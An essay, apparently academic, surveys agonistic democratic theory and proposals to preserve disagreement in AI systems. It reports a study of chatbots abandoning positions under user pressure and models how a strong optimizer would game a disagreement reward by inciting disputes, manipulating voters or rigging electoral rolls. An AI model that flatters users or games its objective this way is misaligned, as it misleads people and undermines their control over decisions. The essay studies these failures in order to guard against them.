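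Mouffe gives a better answer in her earlier essay, where she argues that people become loyal to democracy more through practices and emotional attachment than through argument. Someone who has spent years on a town council, losing votes and then working with the winners, may feel that cheating would betray who they are. Habits like these could restrain people even when they would gain by cheating. But the habits form slowly, and White can fairly reply that telling people politics is about enemies is a poor way to form them.

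### Respect for opponents and attention to losers

Other agonists start from a less hostile picture of politics. In *Identity\Difference*, Connolly (1991) argues that people need differences to have an identity at all. A devout family knows who it is partly by contrast with its secular neighbours. This dependence makes people insecure and puts them under pressure to treat what is merely different as abnormal or evil. Connolly thinks they can learn to resist this pressure, and he asks them to practise "agonistic respect", which means holding their deepest convictions while admitting that others can contest them. The devout family can still disapprove of its neighbours' lives and argue with them.

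White finds Connolly's account more promising than Mouffe's because it treats hostility as a temptation instead of the essence of politics. But he thinks Connolly says too little about equality. Warriors who honour one another in endless combat could show a kind of agonistic respect even if nothing about their way of life were democratic. Mouffe, by contrast, objects that Connolly and Bonnie Honig leave open the hope that politics could one day match ethics completely, a hope she doesn't share.

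Honig (1993), in *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics*, focuses on what settled institutions leave out. She contrasts virtue theorists, among whom she counts Kant and Rawls, with *virtù* theorists, named after Machiavelli's word for political daring and skill. Virtue theorists expect good institutions to fit the people who live under them, while *virtù* theorists think no arrangement can fit everyone. Every settlement has "remainders", and it provokes resistance even if it makes most people freer. Under selection, the remainder might be a boy who failed the exam by one mark, and under common schools, a girl who is bored in every lesson. No design can make later challenges unnecessary, so Honig wants the contest to continue for the sake of the people each design fails.

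Honig also uses the term democratic "taking" to describe how excluded groups have sometimes seized rights instead of waiting for institutions to grant them. White asks how this differs from armed men "taking back" the streets from people protesting against racism. In the preface to the book's thirtieth-anniversary edition, Honig says that her agonism is democratic and committed to shared spaces where people keep resetting the terms of "living together as equals". By that standard, using force to drive others out of the shared space is not democratic taking.

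That answer relies on equality, a substantive value that can't simply be whatever the contest produces. White's own proposal makes it explicit as the "moral equality of voice", which means that everyone who lives under a rule has standing to say no to it and to demand a justification from those who are content with it. An agonist can leave the meaning of equality open to dispute, but a contest in which one side may silence the other won't last, so agonism needs at least this one commitment.

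### Sharing procedures without sharing a view of the good

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that people already have the commitment they need. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), he observed that every society has quarrels and some way of hearing them, whether in courts, councils or negotiations. He thought people learn to weigh reasons privately by copying these public arguments, so even someone who rejects liberal values knows what it is to hear the other side. For Hampshire, hearing the other side is the one principle of fairness that everyone can support, while ideas of the good life vary between societies and conflict. The detailed procedures also vary, and people will argue about those too.

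Hampshire's principle of hearing the other side is less neutral than he hoped. Someone who believes that heretics endanger other people's souls has a reason to silence them, however carefully he weighs his own decisions. Hampshire interrogated Nazi prisoners at the end of the Second World War and knew that some people reject fairness itself. His argument gives others grounds to oppose such people but no way to persuade them. The principle is also quite weak by itself, because a council could listen to every objection and never change a decision.

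Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, asks how people should decide after hearing one another. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he describes two "circumstances of politics": people disagree about what to do, and they need a common decision anyway. If every family could have its own ideal school without making anyone else worse off, they could keep disagreeing about schools without needing politics. Waldron stresses that people disagree about rights and justice as much as about policy. Handing questions of rights to judges doesn't avoid the disagreement, because judges disagree too and settle it by voting.

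Waldron thinks majority voting shows people respect, because it gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's. A coin toss between two options also treats people equally, but it gives their views no weight. Agonists can use his argument, although he doesn't celebrate conflict itself. He admires people's ability to accept a law they voted against.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that Waldron's argument leads to a regress. If disagreement about justice requires a procedure, disagreement about procedures requires another one, and so on. In practice, people stop somewhere because they need a decision, which supports Mouffe's view that every procedure rests on something other than pure reason. Majority voting also leaves a permanent minority with equal votes but no prospect of winning.

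Przeworski explains why that prospect matters even to people who care nothing for fairness. *Democracy and the Market* (1991) describes democracy as a system with fixed procedures and uncertain results. The parties know which results are possible and roughly how likely each one is, but nobody, including those in power, knows who will win or can cancel the result afterwards. Life under a dictator can be just as unpredictable for his subjects, who can't foresee his moods, but he can reverse any result he dislikes.

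Przeworski's point that losers may do better to wait than to fight depends on how likely they are to win later. Suppose a term in office is worth 1, a term out of office is worth 0, and each future term counts for 80% as much as the one before. Holding office in every future term is worth 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 4. A party that has just lost can expect 4p if it accepts the result, where p is its chance of winning each later election. If it revolts, it has a 30% chance of ruling forever, but it loses 0.4 from the fighting. Revolt is therefore worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the party does better to accept defeat if p is above 20%.

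If its rival is in the same position, each party needs at least a 20% chance of winning. An election that meets this condition has an entropy of at least 0.72 bits, out of a maximum of 1. In this example, peace requires at least that much uncertainty about who will win, and a more predictable election would give one party a reason to fight. The minimum depends on the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Value of revolt | Chance of winning needed for the loser to accept defeat |
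|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 | More than 20% |
| Revolts succeed only 10% of the time | 0 | Any chance at all |
| A term out of office is worth 0.25, and failed rebels get nothing | 0.8 | None |

A government that is too strong to overthrow, or generous enough to its opponents, could therefore keep the peace with almost no uncertainty about who will win. Przeworski's argument gives rulers a reason to tolerate contestation only while the losers are dangerous or badly off. An agonist has to add that people who live comfortably but can never win still lack something they are owed.

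### What an agonist would want protected

These writers disagree about where conflict comes from, but their arguments point to four conditions that people need in order to keep fighting as adversaries. A town could violate each condition and still hold regular votes.

| Condition | What it requires | How a town could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Everyone subject to a decision can challenge it and get a hearing as a legitimate opponent | The council stops answering parents who favour selection because it considers them enemies of children |
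| A real chance to win | Challengers can change the result by winning people over | The council redraws the voting districts so that its own side can't lose |
| The possibility of reversal | Losers can reopen a decision while the alternatives still exist | The winners ban any further vote on selection |
| Limits on violence | Nobody uses force to win or to escape a defeat, and the winners leave the losers safe | Armed supporters stand outside the polling stations |

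A party can have a real chance to win without having an equal chance. A party that appeals to 5% of voters should usually lose, and giving it a 5% chance in a lottery wouldn't help, because its chance has to depend on persuading people. Not every decision can be reversible either, because winners who could never do anything permanent would have won very little. A more workable rule would require more support for decisions that are hard to undo, and forbid decisions that end the contest itself.

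The hardest case is a movement that uses its political standing to take away everyone else's. Tolerating it may destroy all four conditions, but excluding it violates the first. Conduct is a safer ground for exclusion than belief, because it is easier to judge in public whether a party has attacked voters or refused to leave office than whether it holds dangerous beliefs. Mouffe's argument implies that even an exclusion based on conduct should remain open to challenge, since the people who decide on it also take part in the political conflict.

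None of the four conditions requires a particular amount of disagreement. A town could vote unanimously for common schools for fifty years and still meet all four, as long as anyone who changed their mind could stand for the council, win and reopen a selective school. A town whose residents argue every day about schools that a distant ministry controls would fail the second condition.

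## Proposals to build disagreement into AI systems

Agonists want people to have standing, a real chance to win and a way to reopen decisions. Those demands now apply to AI systems as well as councils, because these systems advise voters, sort applications and summarize public debates. Researchers have proposed many ways to preserve disagreement in them. Most would protect variety in a system's outputs, some would protect variety in the world, and a few would give people more power to change a decision. A system that advises the ten towns on school places could describe every view of selection fairly and still leave parents no way to overturn a refusal.

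### Living together without converging

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, which holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one set of values. They argue that coherent extrapolated volition and much other work on AI alignment depend on it. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry.

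They drop the axiom because many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. The axiom is about ideal people, so this evidence about real people casts doubt on it without refuting it. The evidence is still relevant to designers, who have to build systems for real people.

Leibo and colleagues propose judging an AI system by whether its behaviour is appropriate to its setting. They picture society as a quilt of communities with different norms, held together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. A mildly offensive joke might suit an assistant for comedy writers but not one for technical support, even if the same model runs both. A single assistant for every setting has to be bland enough for the strictest of them. Their appropriateness framework has four principles:

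1. Contextual grounding: the system receives information about where it is and whom it serves.
2. Community customization: communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
3. Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
4. Polycentric governance: users, developers, platforms and regulators share authority over the system, with defined roles.

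Customization would mainly protect variety within the world, because each town's assistant could fit that town's schools. It might do little for dissenters. A mother who wants selective schools in a town that chose common ones could get an assistant that reflects the majority's norms. Polycentric governance could give her some power, since she could turn to a regulator if the council ignored her. Leibo and colleagues also expect polycentric governance to stop any one group or AI from gaining overwhelming power, which they consider the fundamental risk. But they don't specify who could overrule whom, and they offer no test of the framework.

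Their aim also differs from an agonist's. They want to keep conflict from tearing society apart, and they note that a society can be stable because habit or fear of punishment makes people obey laws they dislike. Hobbes could have accepted that kind of stability, but an agonist would also ask whether those people can change the laws.

*Value Alignment* (2024), a conference paper, finds that discussion of which values to build into AI has mostly assumed a consensus. It offers two alternatives: an agonistic model that draws on Mouffe and a model that draws on the Confucian idea of harmony. The *Zuo Zhuan*, an ancient Chinese chronicle, compares harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients in balance. Difference is therefore valuable, but as part of a whole whose parts work well together. An AI system designed for harmony might protect variety within the world and still treat a long,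 bitter campaign against selection as a failure, whereas an agonist might see the campaign as normal politics.

### Disagreement among the people who train a system

Developers often discard disagreement before a system reaches users. Suppose ten people label online comments as hateful or harmless. All ten label one comment hateful, and only six label another hateful. A majority vote marks both as hateful, so the training data doesn't show that people disagreed about the second.

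In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) use the term "perspectival homogenization" for cases where some part of the development process unjustifiably removes or weakens relevant disagreement. It can happen in a single system, unlike the harms that arise when many decision-makers share one algorithm. They say it has led to models that too often labelled posts in African American English as toxic, and to others that failed to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech.

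Many researchers assume that disagreement matters only for subjective tasks, and that on factual questions it is just error. Fazelpour and Fleisher disagree. Doctors differ over how to label clinical data, for example, and their differences can be informative. They expect disagreement to help most when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge that comes from particular experience. It helps least with routine work. They give four reasons to keep it:

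- People with different backgrounds know different things and make different mistakes. They also prepare more carefully when they expect others to disagree.
- People who have reflected together on a form of oppression and resisted it may notice things that others miss. Belonging to the affected group isn't enough by itself.
- In an argument, each side looks for evidence and checks the other side's. Groups that disagree do better on some logic puzzles.
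- The disagreement itself is evidence of how confident anyone should be.

The fourth reason is the strongest argument for keeping records, because it applies even if nobody discusses the disputed comments. A developer who knows that the vote on a comment was six to four should trust the system less on similar comments.

All four reasons concern knowledge, so, like option value, they don't support keeping a disagreement when there is nothing left to learn from it. Fazelpour and Fleisher also recognize political reasons, but focus on those about knowledge. Their approach protects the variety of views that go into a system and may improve its output. It doesn't by itself give the people who write or label comments any power over how a company uses the system.

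In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) asks who chose the labels. Mushkani says that a system flattens a disputed idea when it turns the idea into a fixed category, loses the disagreement about it, and gives the people affected no real way to challenge the category. Three of Mushkani's own projects on city streets illustrate how this can happen even when researchers consult the public.

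In the first, members of the public and 30 community organizations helped develop 634 ideas about good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Researchers trained an image generator on the majority votes, and people preferred its images to the original model's. Many comparisons came out neutral, and training that needs a winner and a loser can't capture what those answers mean. They might mean that two designs involve different trade-offs, or that a picture can't show what matters.

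The second project trained a model on ratings of 60 places, then used it to score about 45,000 street images for inclusivity. Participants had linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging, which are hard to see in photographs, so the model could end up rewarding attractive streets instead. In the third project, 12 people described 100 scenes on 30 dimensions. On some dimensions they agreed less than chance would predict, so there was no stable right answer to grade a model against.

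Mushkani concludes that a system can produce plural outputs even when people cannot challenge its categories. A model could reflect many views in all three of Sorensen's ways and still rely on a category that nobody affected had a chance to revise. Suppose the ten towns' system ranks children by "academic potential". A father who thinks nobody can measure this at age eleven needs a way to challenge the category, because he would gain little from appealing his daughter's score.

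Mushkani proposes an audit that checks what power people have at each stage of a system's life. Consultation lets them speak, co-design gives them influence over the categories, an appeal obliges a named person to answer, and a veto lets them stop a release. The audit protects people's power to change a decision more directly than the other proposals in this section. Mushkani hasn't tested whether it improves anything, and warns that taking part can become unpaid work for the communities concerned. The three projects show how flattening can happen, but not how common it is.

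### A formula for diversity

Another approach is to have an AI system maximize diversity. In *Structure-Aware Diversity Pursuit as an AI Safety Strategy against Homogenization*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that AI safety research should treat homogenization as a central problem, because models that favour typical outputs underrepresent rare events, original ideas and the stories of minorities.

The designer first lists features that an answer might have, such as mentioning a woman or arguing for selective schools. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 on each feature. The model's average scores are its "core", and an answer's "deviance" is its distance from that core. The diversity score increases when the core moves away from where it was and when answers deviate from the new core. Separate terms reward both fairness, including an even spread across features, and satisfying the designer's constraints.

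The two parts of the diversity score can diverge. For example, a model might argue for common schools in 90% of its answers and for selective schools in the other 10%. Distance here is the largest difference on either feature, the two parts of the score have equal weight, and the score omits an optional term for the variance of the deviance.

| Answers for common and selective schools | Distance from the old core | Average deviance | Diversity score | Evenness (entropy in bits) |
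|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (the present model) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.65 | 0.375 | 1.025 | 0.81 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The diversity score is highest when three quarters of the answers favour selective schools, whereas evenness is highest at an equal split. An optimizer that pursued only the diversity score would therefore replace a strong lean one way with a weaker lean the other way. Similarly, Rios-Sialer proves that the change that maximizes diversity is not the one that most helps underrepresented features. Choosing the weights is therefore a value judgement, as Rios-Sialer acknowledges.

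A constraint could prevent the overshoot here, but someone would have to foresee the problem. Rios-Sialer offers the formula as a foundation for later research and has not tested it on a model. The formula would protect the variety of outputs along the listed features, but it includes no way for people to influence which features are listed.

### Disagreement inside a conversation

A chatbot can express a range of views overall and still agree with everyone it talks to. If it tells parents who favour selection that they are right, and tells their opponents the same, its answers will cover both sides, but no parent will hear an opposing view. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* traces this tendency to agree with users to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them.

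Its alternative has three parts. The assistant should mark the limits of any view it expresses, point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for a reason. The study turns these into a score for how the assistant responds when a user pushes back without giving new evidence:

score = average of S × G × R

S is 1 if the response marks its limits, and G is 1 if it states the conflict; otherwise each is 0. R is 1 if the assistant justifies keeping its position or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 for a mixed case, and 0 if it simply gives in.

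In one example, a user plans to put an emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The assistant warns that the money might lose its value just when the user needs it. The user calls the assistant too cautious and asks it to confirm the plan, and the assistant does. The response scores 0 because the assistant gave in when the user had offered no new reason.

The researchers wrote 198 exchanges of this kind and tested all of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them on GPT-4o. Both models are well behind today's best.

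| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the user's view under pressure | 73% | 81% |
| Changes of position that had a good reason | 18% | 11% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49% | 62% |

The models held out best on questions with checkable facts and gave in most on personal and professional matters. That is bad for anyone who wants disagreements about values to stay visible.

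The figures in the bottom row are probably too high, although the study describes them as a lower limit, because the coders counted ambiguous cases as the model giving in. The simple counts in the table are safer evidence than Claude's average score of 0.21, which looks inconsistent with the formula. The average of a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed the average of any one of them, and only 11.6% of Claude's second responses marked their limits.

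Insistence can also be a good reason to change advice. If a mother repeats that she cares more about her son's friendships than his exam results, an assistant that changes its recommendation has learned something about her values. People will disagree about which changes count as principled, so the study proposes reporting how the score varies with the judges' standards.

An assistant that passed this test would keep disagreement visible in each conversation. Parents who heard the case against their view might challenge the council more effectively, but they would have no more power over the outcome.

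Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with images in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew criticism for adding racial diversity where it made no historical sense, including in images of Nazi soldiers. Shaw and colleagues thought the mistake was to impose a standard of diversity on users without involving them in the argument.

The agonistic image generator searches Wikipedia for pages related to the user's request and ranks them by how controversial they are, measured as the number of edits per editor. A page with 1,000 edits scores 10 if 100 people made them and 2 if 500 people did. A language model then uses the top 20 pages to write descriptions that challenge common assumptions about the subject. The user has to accept one of these descriptions, and may edit it, before the program produces the final images.

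Twenty-nine people, recruited through a university, each made a collage of ten pictures of a subject they chose. They began with a plain generator and then tried to improve the collage with three other generators, in varying order. For each picture a person added, the researchers recorded whether that person had already intended to make it.

| Interface | What it does | Pictures people had already intended |
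|---|---|---|
| Plain | Follows the request | 98% |
| Diverse | Silently adds varied ancestry and gender to the request | 95% |
| Reformulative | Suggests more detailed versions of the request | 90% |
| Agonistic | Presents competing interpretations with sources | 67% |

About a fifth of the pictures people added with the agonistic interface reflected an interpretation they had not started with but accepted as valid. One participant asked for images of the signing of the Declaration of Independence, received some based on Haiti's declaration, and realized she had thought only of the American one. People also cited diversity more often as a reason for adding a picture with this interface (48%) than with the one that forced diversity on them (28%), according to the study's summary.

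The comparison with the reformulative interface is the most informative. Both interfaces offer suggestions to choose from, and people felt about equally in control of both, so the difference probably comes from the content of the suggestions. But the study lasted about an hour per person and can't show whether anyone thought differently a week later. The two lead researchers also coded the interviews about their own design. The interface protects variety of outputs and leaves the final choice to the user, but the people depicted, such as refugees, can't contest how others decide to portray them.

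### More than one model

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt proposes "agonistic machine learning". It would require companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning to explore and enable alternative ways of modelling the same person or event. Because there are always many ways to model a person, this would prevent any single model from being treated as the truth about anyone.

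Hildebrandt gives the example of a program that predicted risk for patients with pneumonia. It performed well on its data but rated people with asthma as low risk. Doctors saw at once that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, not less. Hospitals routinely admitted patients with asthma, and the care they received kept their death rate down. Using the program's predictions to decide whom to admit would have meant sending home some of the patients in most danger. Someone had to question the model's assumptions to find the error, because its accuracy score did not reveal it.

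A learning system needs a task, a measure of success and a set of examples, and Hildebrandt treats the choice of all three as political. She proposes that developers report results on several measures and, if they want to claim that a study confirmed a prediction, register its design in advance. In the ten towns, one model might predict exam results from test scores and another from teachers' reports. If the two disagreed about a girl, her parents would have grounds to contest a refusal. This protects people's power to change a decision if an official has to consider the second model's prediction and can reverse a decision based on the first. Hildebrandt expects the law to impose that duty and doesn't think design alone could.

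Differences between companies' models can also give people alternatives. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the model that wrote it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. This avoids direct questions about a model's opinions, which tend to produce inconsistent answers.

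The ratings varied with both the language and the company's country. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese mostly rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from the same country also differed, with Google's favouring figures with progressive views and xAI's favouring supporters of national sovereignty. So models that use the same metaphor for time can still rate political figures differently. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more or less alike.

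Buyl and colleagues argue that nobody can define a neutral model, so a law requiring neutrality would invite political abuse. They note that variety among models would count as healthy on Mouffe's view, and suggest that regulators protect it by preventing monopolies. This would preserve variety worldwide, but a given person may not have access to it. Someone who can use only models that suit their government finds no opposing views in them, however much foreign models differ. The variety also reflects what companies and governments want, and users may have no influence over either.

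### What the companies write down

AI companies publish documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions, to make the case, when asked, for views it doesn't hold, and by default not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, asked models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant positions fairly.

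These rules protect the variety of views within an answer, but someone still has to decide which questions are contested. If a company came to regard the harm of selection at eleven as established fact, its model could stop giving parents the case for selection. Mouffe would call that a political decision, even if the evidence of harm was good.

Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The Model Spec likewise prohibits using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Rules like these could protect people's ability to contest decisions more directly than balanced answers do. A model that followed them would refuse to help a council cancel an election, regardless of how it answered questions about schools. The constitution also gives high priority to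 not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct Claude, which preserves a form of reversal, though mostly for Anthropic.

Written principles don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. The companies also decide what the documents contain. Anthropic lets anyone reuse its text without permission, so another developer could write a rival version, but Claude's users still have no vote on the original.

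Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. Easy amendment helps correct mistakes, but it also makes it easier to remove protections. By Mushkani's standard, users would have real authority over the text only if they could do more than comment on it, for example if they could require the company to answer objections or could block a change.

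## Whether a strong optimizer can be trusted with contestation as a goal

Most of the rules that AI companies write about power tell a model what to refuse. A bolder proposal would reward an AI system for keeping disagreement alive, so that it worked for contestation as hard as it works for anything else. The simplest such objective is

J = W + λ × D

Here W is people's welfare, D is a score for disagreement, and λ is the weight given to D. A strong optimizer will raise D in the easiest way it can find, so the proposal's effect depends on what D measures. D could measure how evenly people are split, how uncertain the result is, or whether a change in people's views would change the decision. The table applies these scores to four towns.

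| Town | Even split | Uncertainty of the result | Responsiveness to views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone supports common schools, but a new majority could bring selective ones back | 0 | 0 bits | 1 |
| An AI holds support at exactly 50%, so no proposal ever wins a majority | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| 70% support common schools, and a fair coin decides | 0.84 | 1 bit | 0 |
| An AI has talked 55% into supporting common schools, and the town votes | 0.99 | 0 bits | 1 |

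Only the first town clearly meets the conditions that agonists want to protect, yet it gets zero for both the split and the uncertainty.

### Rewarding an even split

A published measure can serve as the score for even splits. Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, define contention as the chance that two people picked at random hold conflicting views. With two sides, one of which has a share p of the population, that chance is 2p(1 − p). It can't exceed one half, so they divide by one half to get a score between 0 and 1:

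contention = 4p(1 − p)

The 2016 Brexit referendum, in which 51.9% voted to leave the European Union, scores 1.00. Whether the government should keep protecting national parks scores 0.26 among users of an American political website.

Dori-Hacohen and colleagues designed this measure of contention to describe disputes, and an optimizer that maximized it would behave strangely. If support for common schools rises from 50% to 60%, contention falls from 1 to 0.96, and at 90% support it falls to 0.36. Winning people over to the leading side therefore lowers the AI's reward, and the AI gains by helping whichever side is behind. If a tie leaves the current policy in place, the two sides will campaign indefinitely without either winning.

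The AI could also start new disputes. In 2015 millions of people argued online about whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold, and that question scores 0.88. People without an opinion lower the score, so the AI would raise it by getting them to take sides. Counting the 41% of eligible Americans who didn't vote in 2016 cuts the presidential election's score from 0.89 to 0.31.

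Dori-Hacohen and colleagues suggest that a full measure of controversy would also include importance. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a version for mixed groups of people and AI systems. The paper multiplies the conflict between two agents' goals by √(w₁ × w₂), where each w is how much an agent cares about the matter, from 0 to 1. This would stop an optimizer from relying on disputes people care little about, such as those over dresses. But if everyone's w rises from 0.25 to 1, the score quadruples, so the AI would have a reason to make parents care more about schools.

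An evenly split public is also the easiest to control. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support and doesn't know which policy it will want next. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones. If the cost grows with the square of the shift, moving support from 80% to 50% costs 225 times as much as moving it from 52% to 50%. Kunievsky proves that such an elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion brings opinion there sooner. The citizens in this model never resist or learn, so it is weak evidence of how real publics would react. It does show that an AI rewarded for even splits would create conditions in which it, or its owner, could decide any question with a small shift in opinion.

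### Rewarding uncertainty

Now let D be the entropy of the result. Suppose common schools would give the town a welfare of 10 and selective schools 6, and the AI picks common schools with probability q. Its objective is

J = 10q + 6(1 − q) + λ × H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy in bits. The best choice satisfies q/(1 − q) = 2^(4/λ). With λ at 4, the AI picks common schools two thirds of the time, and with λ at 1, about 94% of the time. No positive λ makes it choose either option for certain, because entropy rises very steeply as soon as there is any doubt.

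The AI therefore runs a lottery and uses its own estimates of welfare to set the odds, so parents' arguments have no more effect on the result than they would on Przeworski's coin toss for office.

Like an empowerment maximizer, the AI can also raise its score on trivial matters, for example by tossing coins to choose the colours of school doors. If the designer measures how unsure the public is, it can raise the score by suppressing opinion polls.

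### Rewarding responsiveness

A responsiveness score is the share of all possible divisions of opinion in which the decision would follow the majority. A lottery scores zero, while a unanimous town can get full marks because its residents, like Pettit's editors, could still have decided otherwise.

This is the closest of the three to contestation, but it lets the AI try to change people's views. Suppose 45 of 100 parents favour common schools, the AI expects the same welfare as before, and changing six parents' minds would cost c.

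| What the AI does | Welfare | Responsiveness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the vote for selective schools | 6 | 1 | 6 + λ |
| Imposes common schools | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Changes six minds, then holds the vote | 10 − c | 1 | 10 − c + λ |

If λ is above 4, the AI prefers accepting the vote to overruling it. But if c is below 4, it prefers persuasion to acceptance whatever λ is, because both options earn the same λ. Giving responsiveness more weight therefore doesn't stop the AI from manufacturing the opinions it then obeys.

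A designer could tell the AI to respond only to the views people would have held without it. That requires a baseline, which would have the same interference problems as impact measures, and it would discount anything useful people had learned from the AI. The designer also can't simply forbid persuasion. Argyle et al. (2025) point out that democracies depend on it to build coalitions, although people have worried about demagogues since ancient Greece. The designer would have to distinguish helping people judge from bypassing their judgement, and any formula for that would give the AI something else to exploit.

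### Goodhart's law and value fragility

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once governments used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar form of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Towns where people can challenge decisions probably have closer votes and less predictable results, on average, than towns run by a local boss. This correlation holds while nobody is producing close votes for their own sake, but an AI rewarded for close votes would break it.

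In mild cases of Goodhart's law, optimizing a measure further just stops helping. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, worry more about a strong form, in which higher scores go with worse results, possibly without limit. They argue that nobody can tell in advance where results will start to worsen, so developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how far they optimize. They also argue that a perfect score wouldn't be enough. Training uses a finite set of examples, a model of limited size and an imperfect search, so the resulting model won't exactly pursue the objective it was trained on. For example, an AI trained to protect contestation, using towns where challengers hold noisy meetings, might learn to value noise instead.

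Their case for the strong form is weaker than their case for the mild one. They infer that the strong form is the likely default because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow and nobody has shown that real systems meet them. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that a particular score will fail badly.

A related claim, value fragility, holds that a world optimized very hard for one set of values will contain little of worth by the standards of a slightly different set. Suppose one designer wants councils to hold many hearings, and another wants hearings that sometimes change a decision. The two would mostly approve of the same ordinary councils. But a strong optimizer with the first designer's goal could produce a council that holds hearings constantly and never changes a decision. Ordinary councils are a small sample of the possible ones, and the designers'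 agreement about them needn't extend to the extremes.

Nobody has worked out when value fragility holds. It fails for some pairs of goals, since someone who wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a world full of them. It also weakens if an optimizer places some value on how things go by other people's standards. This favours including contestation in an AI's values, because respecting opponents partly means caring how things go by their standards. But an AI could also slightly misunderstand what that respect involves.

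### Contestation as a constraint

Designers could require the AI to pursue welfare only in ways that leave people able to challenge decisions, instead of rewarding it when people disagree. The AI would then gain nothing by dividing a contented town into factions or choosing door colours at random.

Much depends on whether the constraint covers outcomes or actions. Marklund and colleagues distinguish consequentialist objectives, which concern what happens, from deontological ones, which concern what the agent does. "Votes must decide school policy" is a constraint on outcomes, and the AI that changes six minds satisfies it. Under another outcome constraint, ensuring that nobody ever rigs a vote, an AI might put the whole town under surveillance. "Never alter the electoral roll, and send no political messages that people haven't asked for" is a constraint on actions. It blocks the obvious ways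 to change six minds and doesn't task the AI with policing anyone else.

Rules about actions have their own gaps. A strong optimizer will look for actions the rules omit, such as timing a popular bus service to start the week before the vote. The rules also don't oblige the AI to help if somebody else cancels the election. Marklund and colleagues point out that the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things people don't know how to do, which depends on judging outcomes. A designer gives up more of that promise by spelling out the permitted actions more completely.

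Strict constraints can also produce stalemate, because almost any decision makes some later challenge harder. Building a common school uses land that a selective school might have needed, so an AI forbidden to reduce anyone's ability to reverse a policy could not build anything. A looser rule needs a threshold. Whoever sets it decides which losses people have to accept, and an AI that can influence that person can get around the rule.

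### Weaker optimization

If the danger comes from optimizing a flawed score too hard, an AI could optimize it less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed a way to do this called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

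A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a careful official might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If D(a) is now the base probability of action a, then, apart from ties at the cutoff,

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the official. Suppose the official is equally likely to draft any of 1,000 plans, and the plans' scores are spaced evenly from 0.1 to 100. The highest-scoring plan secretly removes opponents from the electoral roll, which does 1,000 units of harm that the score leaves out.

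| The AI picks from | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan | Average score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the plans | 50.05 | 0.1% | 49.05 |
| The top 10% | 95.05 | 1% | 85.05 |
| The top 1% | 99.55 | 10% | −0.45 |
| Only the best plan | 100 | 100% | −900 |

Picking from the top tenth gets most of the benefit and little of the harm. But the right fraction, q, depends on how much harm the score omits, which the designer doesn't know.

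*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on the good that the score omits. If the hidden benefits of the official's plans can be arbitrarily large, only straightforward imitation has a guarantee. For instance, an official might spend hours listening to parents, which earns no points, and a quantilizer would tend to discard plans that include this.

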